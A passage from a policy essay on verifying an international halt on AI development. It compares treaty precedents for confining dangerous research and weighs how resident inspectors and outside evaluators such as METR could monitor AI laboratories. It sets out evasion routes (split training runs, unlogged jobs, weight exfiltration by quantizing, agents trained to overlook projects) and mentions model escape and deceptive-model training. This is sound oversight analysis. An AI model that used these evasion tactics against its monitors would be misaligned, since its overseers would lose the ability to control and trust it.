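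The laboratory should therefore end a state's access on the day it gives notice of withdrawal, even if its membership lasts longer. Its nationals would lose their logins, the remaining administrators would change the keys, and all work on shared models would stop. The parties could agree in advance to return each model to whoever supplied it and to erase any version that the laboratory had made more dangerous. If unlocking the weights required both powers' consent, they would stay locked after a withdrawal unless the treaty provided otherwise, and keeping them locked is probably the right default.

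Rules of this kind cannot take back what researchers have learned. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that researchers sign contracts forbidding similar work after they leave. A court might enforce such a contract against a company that hired a former researcher, but not against a government that had left the treaty and called its scientists home. States may also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Finke notes that many other members still do not recognize the withdrawal.

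### What CERN offers as a model

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that states can own a laboratory together for decades. Its members govern it through a council in which each has one vote, and they share the cost roughly according to national income. The laboratory straddles the border between Switzerland and France, and both countries grant it legal immunity. An AI laboratory could copy the shared budget and the host agreements.

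An international facility for exempt research could not be as open as CERN. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so members have little reason to steal data or worry about what physicists know when they go home. A laboratory for dangerous AI research would have to withhold many results and guard against its own members.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds CERN a poor model for a different reason, which is that AGI would have mainly commercial uses. Forethought prefers Intelsat, an international organization founded to own and run a satellite network. That reasoning applies to a project that sells AI, but a laboratory confined to exempt research would have nothing to sell and is closer to CERN in that respect.

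### Escape, theft and the spread of skills

The facility might lose control of a dangerous model, because its researchers would be making models worse on purpose and keeping many of them in one place. Hausenloy and colleagues propose disconnecting the computers from the internet and dividing the work so that few people know all of it. The remaining risk should be compared with the risk of doing the same experiments in many ordinary laboratories. If twenty laboratories each ran a 1% risk of an escape every year, the chance of at least one escape in a given year would be about 18%. A single facility doing all their work could be several times as risky as any one of them and still be safer overall. This comparison doesn't hold if the facility takes on experiments that nobody would otherwise have dared to do.

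A single site is also an attractive target for thieves, and Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make information harder to secure. The partners can leave less to steal by erasing models after each project. A laboratory that only tests existing models would concentrate far less power than one that builds superintelligence, but its reports could still determine whether the halt continues, so both governments would try to influence them.

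Centralization may also slow the research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, but this would mean guarding more sites.

Experts from both sides would take new skills home. A Chinese or American researcher who had spent two years drawing out models' hacking skills could do the same work in their own country. The 1946 consultants accepted a similar spread of knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss their plan might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb program, and knowledge would become widespread once the plan was in full operation. Sharing a skill is easier to accept when both sides already have it, as they largely do with fine-tuning, than when one side brings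 a method the other lacks.

### Companies and their own models

Unlike the 1946 plan, a plan for AI would have to deal with private companies that own the dangerous technology. If all dangerous-capability research had to take place at the facility, an AI company could not legally test in its own labs whether its model helps people attack computer networks. It would have to hand over the model for testing in front of a rival state's scientists or release it without a proper test, and some companies would choose not to test.

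Models that anyone can download don't raise this problem. For other models, the company could bring an encrypted copy, keep part of the key and have its own engineers present. Forethought proposes that the international project contract its development work to one or more companies. A safety laboratory could hire companies in the same way, but this would bring back the overlap between safety staff and developers.

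A narrower monopoly would probably work better. Companies and national laboratories would keep research on small models and the routine tests that leave a model's weights unchanged. Only the facility would fine-tune large models for dangerous skills or train them on examples of deception. Those projects are fewer, need more chips and are easier to recognize, so the 1946 argument applies best to them. The rules for smallpox research and for the most dangerous chemical agents are similarly narrow. The treaty's size limit would determine whether the hacking experiment, at 100 billion parameters, had to be done at the facility, and a state that wanted to cheat would work on models just below that limit.

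## What happened when other treaties confined dangerous research to named sites?

Governments have confined research on chemical warfare agents and live smallpox virus, which states once made into weapons, to named sites. Both arrangements are still running, and international inspectors visit the sites and report publicly.

### One small facility per state for chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons but lets members make small amounts of the agents so that doctors can test antidotes and armies can test their masks and detectors. AI researchers make deceptive models for much the same reason.

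The strictest rules cover the chemicals on the convention's Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, the Indian national authority's copy of the lists, gives the criteria for Schedule 1, which include how lethal a chemical is and whether it has "little or no use" for anything the convention permits.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the limits. A state may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, meaning defense against chemical weapons. Production belongs in a "single small-scale facility", with smaller allowances elsewhere:

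| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | Within the state's one tonne | Yes |
| One additional facility | Protection | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g each | No |

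In the single facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits slow production but don't cap it, because staff could run many batches a year. However, inspectors can easily check a vessel's size. The one-tonne limit is also tiny compared with an arsenal. Eight states declared about 70,500 tonnes of weapons based on these chemicals, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections.

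A state that plans a new facility must send the OPCW the facility's location, diagrams and a list of equipment at least 180 days before work begins. Every year it must report what the facility made, by what method and from which ingredients, how much the staff used and for what, and the largest amount stored at any time. It must also forecast the next year's production 90 days before that year starts. A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, both states must give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on.

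At the single facility, inspectors check that the declared quantities are right and that the total stays within a tonne, without having to judge what the chemists are trying to achieve. Inspections at the 10 kg sites are harder because inspectors must also judge whether the quantities fit the declared purpose and whether anyone has diverted the chemicals to another use.

The convention's exemption for ordinary laboratories does not cover protective work, so a state has to declare even a few grams made for testing gas masks. Protective research is the closest of the four purposes to weapons research. An AI agreement could likewise require states to declare all research like the hacking experiment, whatever its size.

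### What the chemical inspectors have found

At the end of 2024, 24 states had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, so most of those states had only one. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also lists 24 states that forecast Schedule 1 activity for 2026, including the United States, China, Britain, India, Iran and Pakistan. Three of the 24 filed late. Russia is not on the list, which may mean that it has no such facility.

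Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024 and spent about 21 inspector-days on each, compared with about 8 at an ordinary chemical plant. They recorded no uncertainties in any of that year's 200 industry inspections. Eleven of the 200 raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend adding information to the declarations, but the OPCW does not say how many of these concerned Schedule 1. These results are decent evidence that states run their declared facilities as they say they do, but they don't cover undeclared facilities. Members can request challenge inspections of those under the convention, but none did in 2024.

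Transfer records show how much easier it is to track a few careful users. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, and both the sender and the recipient declared 28 of them. The less dangerous chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have many industrial uses, and states trade them by the thousand tonnes. For 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to need declaring, the sender's and recipient's declarations did not match. Most of these discrepancies are presumably clerical, but a real diversion would be hard to spot among them.

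According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members did not amend the list until 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The convention bans any poison intended as a weapon, so it already prohibited using the newly listed chemicals as weapons, but for 22 years the tonne limit and the Schedule 1 declarations had not covered them. AI methods change much faster than nerve agents, so a list of restricted training techniques would need revision every few months.

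### Two laboratories for smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. By the mid-1980s, only two centers, one American and one Soviet, still held known stocks of the virus, and other laboratories had given theirs up. The virus is now kept at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk that once worked on biological weapons. The rules restricting it to these sites come from WHO and the resolutions of its assembly of member states, not from a treaty.

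The rules for smallpox research are stricter than those for chemicals. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), any experiment on the live virus needs WHO's permission in advance and must take place in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. Nobody may alter the virus's genes or try to produce live virus from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. But WHO's expert committee had once recommended letting both teams insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test drugs, Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox*.

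In 1999, WHO set up the committee that reviews each proposal for research on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says that the members come from every WHO region, so scientists from countries without the virus have a say in what the two countries that hold it may do. The committee only gives advice, and WHO's staff grant the permission. In 2018, the staff approved all ten continuing projects that the committee had assessed. The approvals can be quite specific. WHO's list for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing 40 virus samples in Atlanta and 50 in Russia.

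### What the smallpox inspectors see

WHO sends independent experts to each site, in principle every two years. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017, when the team spent one day inspecting the building. The inspectors checked the stocks, the logbooks and an electronic inventory that records every change, and two of them were allowed into the vault. They chose security footage to check whether staff had followed the written procedure when moving material. Their complaints were minor, such as training records without the trainer's signature.

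Two representatives of VECTOR also attended, which makes this one of the closest precedents for rival states observing each other's exempt research. They came to share good practice and to assure both sides of equal treatment, but had to leave when the inspectors conferred and when the team gave the CDC its results.

However, these safety inspections would probably miss a forbidden experiment. WHO announces the visits and, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, usually schedules them after the laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, so that the team can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. The 2017 team therefore saw no research. An AI inspector who visited only while the cluster was switched off could count the chips and read the logs, but would have to rely on the laboratory's own account for much of the rest.

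Inspections have also fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show a gap of more than four and a half years at VECTOR, from February 2019 to October 2023, and one of three years in Atlanta. The pandemic probably explains part of this. Inspections have since resumed and continued despite very bad relations between the two host countries. A team visited VECTOR in November 2025, during the war in Ukraine. Another visited Atlanta in April 2026, although President Trump had ordered American withdrawal from WHO the year before. WHO (2026) reports that the Atlanta team found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to address lesser issues.

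### A temporary exemption that has lasted decades

WHO's members never meant the research to be permanent. In 1996 they resolved that the remaining smallpox virus should be destroyed. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), in 1999 they allowed both sites to keep it until 2002 at the latest, so that scientists could finish essential work. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) reports that they then extended the permission. In 2011 they reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed, but set no date. In 2024 they endorsed keeping it, with another review due by 2029.

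Critics have long argued that the research is no longer needed. In 2012, the People's Health Movement, an activist network, and two other groups delivered the *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* to WHO's board. The statement pointed out that WHO's own review had found the program close to its end, and that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling toward zero.

By 2018 the committee was divided over which research still needed live virus. Beyond the studies already approved, most members saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, and they disagreed about diagnostic tests. Most thought drug research still needed it, particularly to produce a second antiviral that worked differently from the one American regulators had just approved. Those regulators approved a second drug in 2021, but the committee now advises by consensus that the two sites keep the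 virus, to prepare for a smallpox outbreak and to help against mpox, a related disease.

That may well be good advice, since mpox is spreading and the research has produced useful drugs. But as scientists achieved the exemption's original aims, new reasons were given for it, and it continued. The two hosts also have little reason to be the first to destroy their stocks. When ministers considered destruction in 2014, The Independent noted that tension over Ukraine was likely to increase doubts about whether either country would destroy everything. An exemption for AI research could easily be extended in the same way, because there will always be a newer model to test.

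### Why counting works for chemicals and viruses

Both arrangements depend on a material that can be counted. A vial of virus is in one place at a time, so a theft leaves the inventory one short, and a witness can confirm that a vial has been destroyed. In 2014, WHO experts watched South Africa destroy its cloned fragments of smallpox DNA.

Even with honest hosts, the count is only as accurate as the first inventory. In June 2014, staff at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus, including one previously unrecorded strain.

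Model weights are much harder to account for, because copying them leaves the original in place. At two bytes for each of its 100 billion parameters, the hacking model would take up about 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit network link could transmit that in under three minutes, and the laboratory's inventory would still be complete. An observer who watched an administrator erase the model would know only that one copy was gone. A model could also attack a million computers without being used up, whereas chemists consume a nerve agent when they test a mask with it.

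Smallpox is becoming a little more like software, because the virus can now be made from information. In January 2016 WHO updated its rules on smallpox DNA to take account of synthetic biology. Later that year, researchers told WHO's committee that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO's members also recognized that year that someone could make smallpox virus from public information with common laboratory techniques. The 20% limit in WHO's rules is perhaps the nearest precedent for controlling a dangerous file, but it is a weak one because the genome sequence is already public and WHO relies on each state to turn its recommendations into national rules. Copying model weights also doesn't require the laboratory and considerable skill needed to build a virus.

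### Would a cap on computing time do the same job?

Computing time is easier to control than model weights, because inspectors can count chips and meters can record how much computation the chips perform. An agreement could therefore let each state keep one declared facility for exempt research, with a yearly allowance of computation and a limit on how many chips may work together. These limits would play the same role as the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne cap and its limits on the size of reaction vessels.

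Suppose the allowance were 10^24 FLOP a year, the 2025 draft's limit for a single training run. About 32 H100s at full speed would use it up in a year. That is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the state could not use the exemption to train a leading model. But it would be enough for more than 1,600 hacking experiments, or for about a thousand tests of new training methods at 10^21 FLOP each. If the agreement cut the allowance to a hundredth, the state could still run ten tests of training methods, and its honest researchers could run only 16 hacking experiments.

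The one-tonne limit works because a useful arsenal is thousands of times larger than the amount legitimate research needs. A cap on computing time should work reasonably well for training large models, where there is a similar gap, but not for research on better methods, where legitimate and forbidden experiments are about the same size. The one-tonne limit also applies to a state's total stock, whereas the computing allowance limits only what a laboratory does in a year, so weights and methods would accumulate with no limit on the total.

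General-purpose AI models would also be harder to confine because businesses everywhere want them. Few people had a legitimate reason to want sarin or smallpox virus, so confining sarin to 28 facilities and smallpox virus to two upset hardly anyone. Very few businesses want a model deliberately trained to deceive people or attack networks, so such models could form a kind of Schedule 1 for AI. The restriction would matter most for leading models whose developers have never released the weights. Only a few organizations hold these, just as only a few laboratories held smallpox virus when they agreed to give it up.

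One advantage of easy copying is that erasing a dangerous model is a much smaller step than destroying the last smallpox virus, because researchers could make the model again from the original weights and the training recipe if they needed it. An AI agreement could therefore reverse the smallpox default. Permission for each project would expire on a fixed date, and the laboratory would erase its models unless both sides voted to renew.

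## What would observers and foreign colleagues inside a laboratory detect?

The smallpox inspectors visit every few years, usually during the annual shutdown, and stay a few days. An AI agreement could instead keep foreigners in the laboratory all year, so they see the research itself. The most developed plan dates from August 2026, and its proponents think it could police a slowdown without any new technology.

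### Whole-Lab Inspection

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, set out their plan for "Whole-Lab Inspection" in the AI Frontiers commentary that also proposed an explicit exemption for safety training. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could go almost anywhere in the buildings. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security, but could not operate anything.

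The plan relies on records that companies already keep. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every job submitted to the cluster. Inspectors would get read-only access to these records, along with the company's messages, work logs and code. They could have AI agents search the files for possible violations, then question staff and examine the hardware themselves. They might start looking for forbidden research in the jobs that use the most computing power.

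That order makes sense for catching a company automating AI research on a large scale, which is what Choussat and Khoja fear most. It is less useful for exempt research. The hacking experiment used eight chips for less than a day, so it would be near the bottom of the inspectors' list.

Inspectors with read-only access also see only what the company has logged. A cheating state could order the company to run some jobs without logging them. Inspectors could fit their own electricity meters and compare the power used with the logged jobs, which should expose a large secret run. But in a cluster of 10,000 chips, running eight extra chips would raise consumption by less than 0.1%, too little for anyone to notice.

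The embedded auditors in Article IX of the 2025 draft are a looser version of the same idea. Scher and colleagues list them among the methods that the technical body could adopt, along with interviews of researchers and checks on where they work. The United States and China would supply the auditors, but only for selected high-risk organizations, and the article does not specify what they may read. Their findings would go into reports for the council, which would leave out as many secrets as possible. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence alliances, under which nobody passes information on without the consent of the agency that supplied it. That rule would need an exception for evidence of cheating, because the host would be the supplier and could otherwise withhold consent.

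*Article IX* of the companion treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives the job to auditors from the treaty's own agency and adds researchers' whereabouts to the list of things to monitor. A host might find an auditor from a neutral country easier to accept, but a suspicious government would probably trust its own people's observations more.

### What each person would notice

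Suppose the hacking laboratory admits three foreigners. An observer sits with the team and may ask questions. A colleague belongs to the team and writes some of its code. A log reviewer works down the hall and reads the code, the job records and the network traffic. The table gives a rough estimate of what each would notice.

| Violation | Observer | Foreign colleague | Log reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
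| Training run above the limit | Probably, from the number of busy chips | Only if their own team runs it | Almost certainly |
| Banned project with a safety label | Perhaps, after several rounds | Probably, if the team includes them in its discussions | Seldom, from a single experiment |
| Copied weights | Only if it happens in front of them | Only if somebody tells them | Yes, if the copy crosses a monitored network |
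| Useful method carried out in someone's head | No | Knows the method, but not who has passed it on | Only if the method turns up in later training |

An oversized run is the easiest violation to catch. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run needs about 400 H100s working on one job to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Scher notes that software could help classify what chips are doing from their power draw and memory use, without anyone reading the code. The obvious way to cheat is to split the run into a hundred jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each under a different project's name and each starting from the weights the previous job saved. The reviewer would therefore have to trace where each job got its starting weights and add up the computation behind the final model.

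A mislabeled project is much harder for the reviewer to detect, because its files could match an honest project's. An observer who stayed for months would have a better chance of seeing signs of development, such as a team that never moves on to another model.

Foreign colleagues have the best chance of detecting a problem. A colleague who helps choose the next experiment will hear the reasons for it, and can object that earlier rounds had already made the estimate firm enough. The team could hold the real discussion without them, but people tend to notice when their coworkers keep meeting separately. However, a colleague might know one project thoroughly and have no idea what happens elsewhere in the laboratory, or what happens to the project's weights and methods once these leave the building.

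### Checking what leaves the building

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left. The Americans went to Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and the Soviets went to Magna, near Salt Lake City. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside.

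The American monitors watched the gate and the fence, measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and checked their contents with an X-ray machine. They could also look into an opened missile canister up to eight times a year, but they did not enter the production halls. The arrangement lasted from 1988 to 2001 under that treaty, and a later treaty kept Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. Relations between the two countries changed a great deal in those two decades, so the long American presence is good evidence that rivals can tolerate resident monitors for a long time.

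It is weaker evidence that monitors could stop weights from leaving. A missile needs a railcar or a very large truck, while the hacking model's 200 gigabytes fit on a memory card smaller than a fingernail. Guards would have to search everyone who left, and could still easily miss the card. Scher suggests keeping high-risk researchers in secured rooms, like those governments use for secret documents, where nobody may bring a personal device. This would make it harder for an individual to steal the weights, but the host's own security service might steal them.

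The network connection is easier to guard than the door. If the laboratory's only link to the outside carried one megabit a second, copying the model would take more than 18 days of continuous transmission. A thief could cut this to under five days by storing each weight less precisely, at four bits instead of sixteen. A meter on the line would reveal either transfer, as long as both sides controlled the meter. Monitors could detect the transfer without understanding the model, roughly as monitors at Votkinsk could tell that something large had left without understanding missile design.

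Guards can't check what a researcher remembers. If the hacking team discovers a better way to train models by trial and error, one of its members could explain it to a military laboratory over dinner. The log reviewer might find the experiments that led to the discovery, but the records wouldn't show that anyone had passed it on. Scher proposes testing finished models for gains in ability that their known training doesn't explain. He says such a test could justify an investigation but not prove a violation, partly because nobody can predict very well how capable a model should be.

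A foreign colleague would also learn the method, so the host could not keep it to itself, and the colleague's government would know what to look for in the host's later training runs. But two countries would then have the method instead of one.

### How many violations would a sample catch?

Inspectors can't study every experiment closely, so they would have to take a sample. If they examine a share *s* of the experiments, and recognize a violation in front of them with probability *r*, then each violation has a chance *sr* of being caught. The chance of catching at least one of *k* violations is

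1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*.

If inspectors examine 10% of the experiments and recognize half of the violations they see, each violation has a 5% chance of discovery. The inspectors have a 64% chance of catching at least one violation if the laboratory commits 20, but only a 23% chance if it commits 5.

| Share examined (*s*) | Chance of recognition (*r*) | At least one of 5 violations | At least one of 20 violations |
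|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 23% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% | 23% | 64% |

*s* and *r* count equally in the formula, so examining every experiment with a 5% chance of recognition is no better than examining a tenth of them with a 50% chance. In practice, *r* is harder to raise. The states can raise *s* by hiring more inspectors or using software to screen the records, but raising *r* requires people who can tell that an ordinary-looking experiment is a step in a banned program, and sometimes the experiment itself contains no evidence of that. The cheat also has far more control over *r*, because it can decide how innocent each experiment looks but can't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

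The calculation rests on several assumptions, most of which favor the inspectors. Every experiment must appear in the records the inspectors sample from. They must choose at random, without the host's advice. One discovery must be enough, which is true only if the accusing state can convince others.

The formula also assumes that recognizing one violation is independent of recognizing the next. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because a laboratory that found a good disguise would use it every time. In the extreme case, the inspectors either see through the disguise whenever they meet it or never do. The chance of catching at least one violation is then

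*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*],

which for 20 violations gives 44%, not 64%. It can never exceed *r*, however many violations the laboratory commits and however many experiments the inspectors read.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year, of which 5 are violations, and the inspectors examine 100. If they wrongly suspect 5% of the honest experiments they examine, they will raise about five false alarms a year and catch a real violation about once every four years. Only about one in twenty of their suspicions would be correct, and the host could cite that record to dismiss a correct one.

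The two governments could estimate *r* by having trusted researchers plant harmless imitations of violations in the records and counting how many the inspectors find, much as airport authorities send fake weapons through their own scanners. The result would probably overstate *r*, because a state would not reveal its best ways of hiding violations in a test.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

American nuclear power has the longest record of resident inspection, and Scher cites it as the precedent for his auditors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and can enter most of the plant.

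In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel over several years. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized coolant.

Resident inspectors were working at the plant while this happened. The lid is hard to reach when a reactor is running, but rust was also clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and deposits from the coolant were building up on the air coolers. The inspectors knew of some of these signs but did not connect them with a hole in the reactor. The company had also misled the commission about the condition of the lid and how well it had inspected the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

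In the formula's terms, *s* was high and *r* was low, because the inspectors had the evidence in front of them and took it for a maintenance problem. Davis-Besse was one plant among dozens, and it is notorious partly because nothing else like it has happened, so it doesn't prove that resident inspectors are useless. But its inspectors spoke the same language as the staff and had legal authority, advantages that a foreign observer would lack. They were also looking for physical damage, which leaves rust on the filters, whereas a mislabeled experiment might leave no symptoms.

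Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to a different precedent, the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. They argue that if inspectors could do that, inspectors can certainly check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. Inspectors can read the logs, but searching them for signs of a banned program requires more interpretation than counting warheads. It is closer to what the inspectors at Davis-Besse had to do.

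### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside reviewers, though none represents a rival state. The most experienced is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, formerly ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before its release. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

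Two later reviews suggest how much private evidence can change an outsider's conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed with the company that the risk was probably low. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. An observer who had read only the public version would have had a higher and less accurate opinion of that monitoring.

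The other review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI had not yet doubled the pace, while the private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR had access to the private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. Neither version of the report was false, but a company can mislead people just by choosing which true things to publish, so a treaty inspector would also need the internal documents.

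These reviewers could also see only what the company chose to show them. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

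If a laboratory holds an exemption for safety work, the share of its computing power that really goes to safety is probably the most useful thing a reviewer could check. Anthropic had no treaty obligation to let anyone find this out, and there may have been an ordinary reason for dropping the check. A treaty would have to make such access a right.

An agreement would also have to settle what inspectors may report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers had to trust its judgment. Two rival governments would be unlikely to trust each other's inspectors in this way. They could agree to let inspectors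 show the full evidence to a small joint panel and publish only the finding.

### When the observer fails

An observer who spends years in a laboratory may come to depend on it. METR's experience is relevant here, although METR is a friendly visitor. One member of its team at Anthropic discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR admitted criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does use the access and free model time that companies provide.

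Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its people are too close socially to those they review, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges says an accountant with similar connections would have to give up the audit. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

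Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic keeps the right to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

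A treaty could solve part of this problem by barring the host from ending an inspector's access, hiring the inspector afterwards or paying the inspector's salary. A Chinese inspector in California is also less likely than a local one to share a social circle with the people they inspect. Bribery and blackmail would be the greater danger. Rotating inspectors every year or two would help against both, but each new inspector would need months to learn what is normal in that laboratory.

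Finding enough competent inspectors would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. If 20 laboratories each took five inspectors from each side, the two governments would need 200 people. Not all of them would need to be as good as those few hundred, but the ones who judge unusual experiments should be. Those inspectors would also be the best able to understand a company's secrets, although Choussat and Khoja think those secrets leak anyway. Joint staffing should make such people easier to recruit, since the job includes research.

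Human inspectors, even excellent ones, read much more slowly than AI agents can write. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. An AI agent that writes 50 words a second around the clock produces about 4.3 million words a day, enough to occupy 36 readers. A laboratory with 100 such agents would need 3,600 people just to read their output. These speeds are only illustrative, but AI is clearly taking over more of the work. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

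Inspectors would therefore have to use AI for most of the reading. Choussat and Khoja suggest using either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's agents would know its systems better, but a host that wanted to cheat could train them to overlook certain projects, and the inspectors might never find out. An outside model avoids this problem but gives a foreign system access to everything in the laboratory. Such monitoring is also immature. During a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents.

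The agreement could also slow the agents down. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors limit how long agents may work on their own and stop them from starting training runs without a person's approval. On an exempt project, a team member would have to approve each run and record the reason, and an inspector could question that person the same day. This would sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents useful for safety research. The approval requirement would also fail if people approved hundreds of runs a day without reading them, so inspectors should check how long each approval took.

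## Could national AI institutes host foreign observers?

A government could admit a foreign observer to its own AI testing institute far more easily than it could place one in a private AI company, which it would have to persuade or overrule. Several governments have set up such institutes since 2023, and the institutes already do some of the work that a safety research exemption would cover, especially research on dangerous capabilities.

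### What access the institutes have

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as part of the science ministry. It studies what advanced models can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. It is best known for testing models before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But no law requires companies to provide their models, so the institute depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies.

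That arrangement briefly broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Anthropic then restricted British access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The White House gave way after 17 days, following lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

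The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. These agreements are voluntary too, and CAISI can't block a model's release. Its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

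Security agencies do much of the most sensitive American testing. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified test of models' hacking skills, which these agencies lead in coordination with CAISI. The order also encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The White House settled the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they were still unpublished. Since 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

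The British institute also has security ties. Its vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### What an observer there would learn

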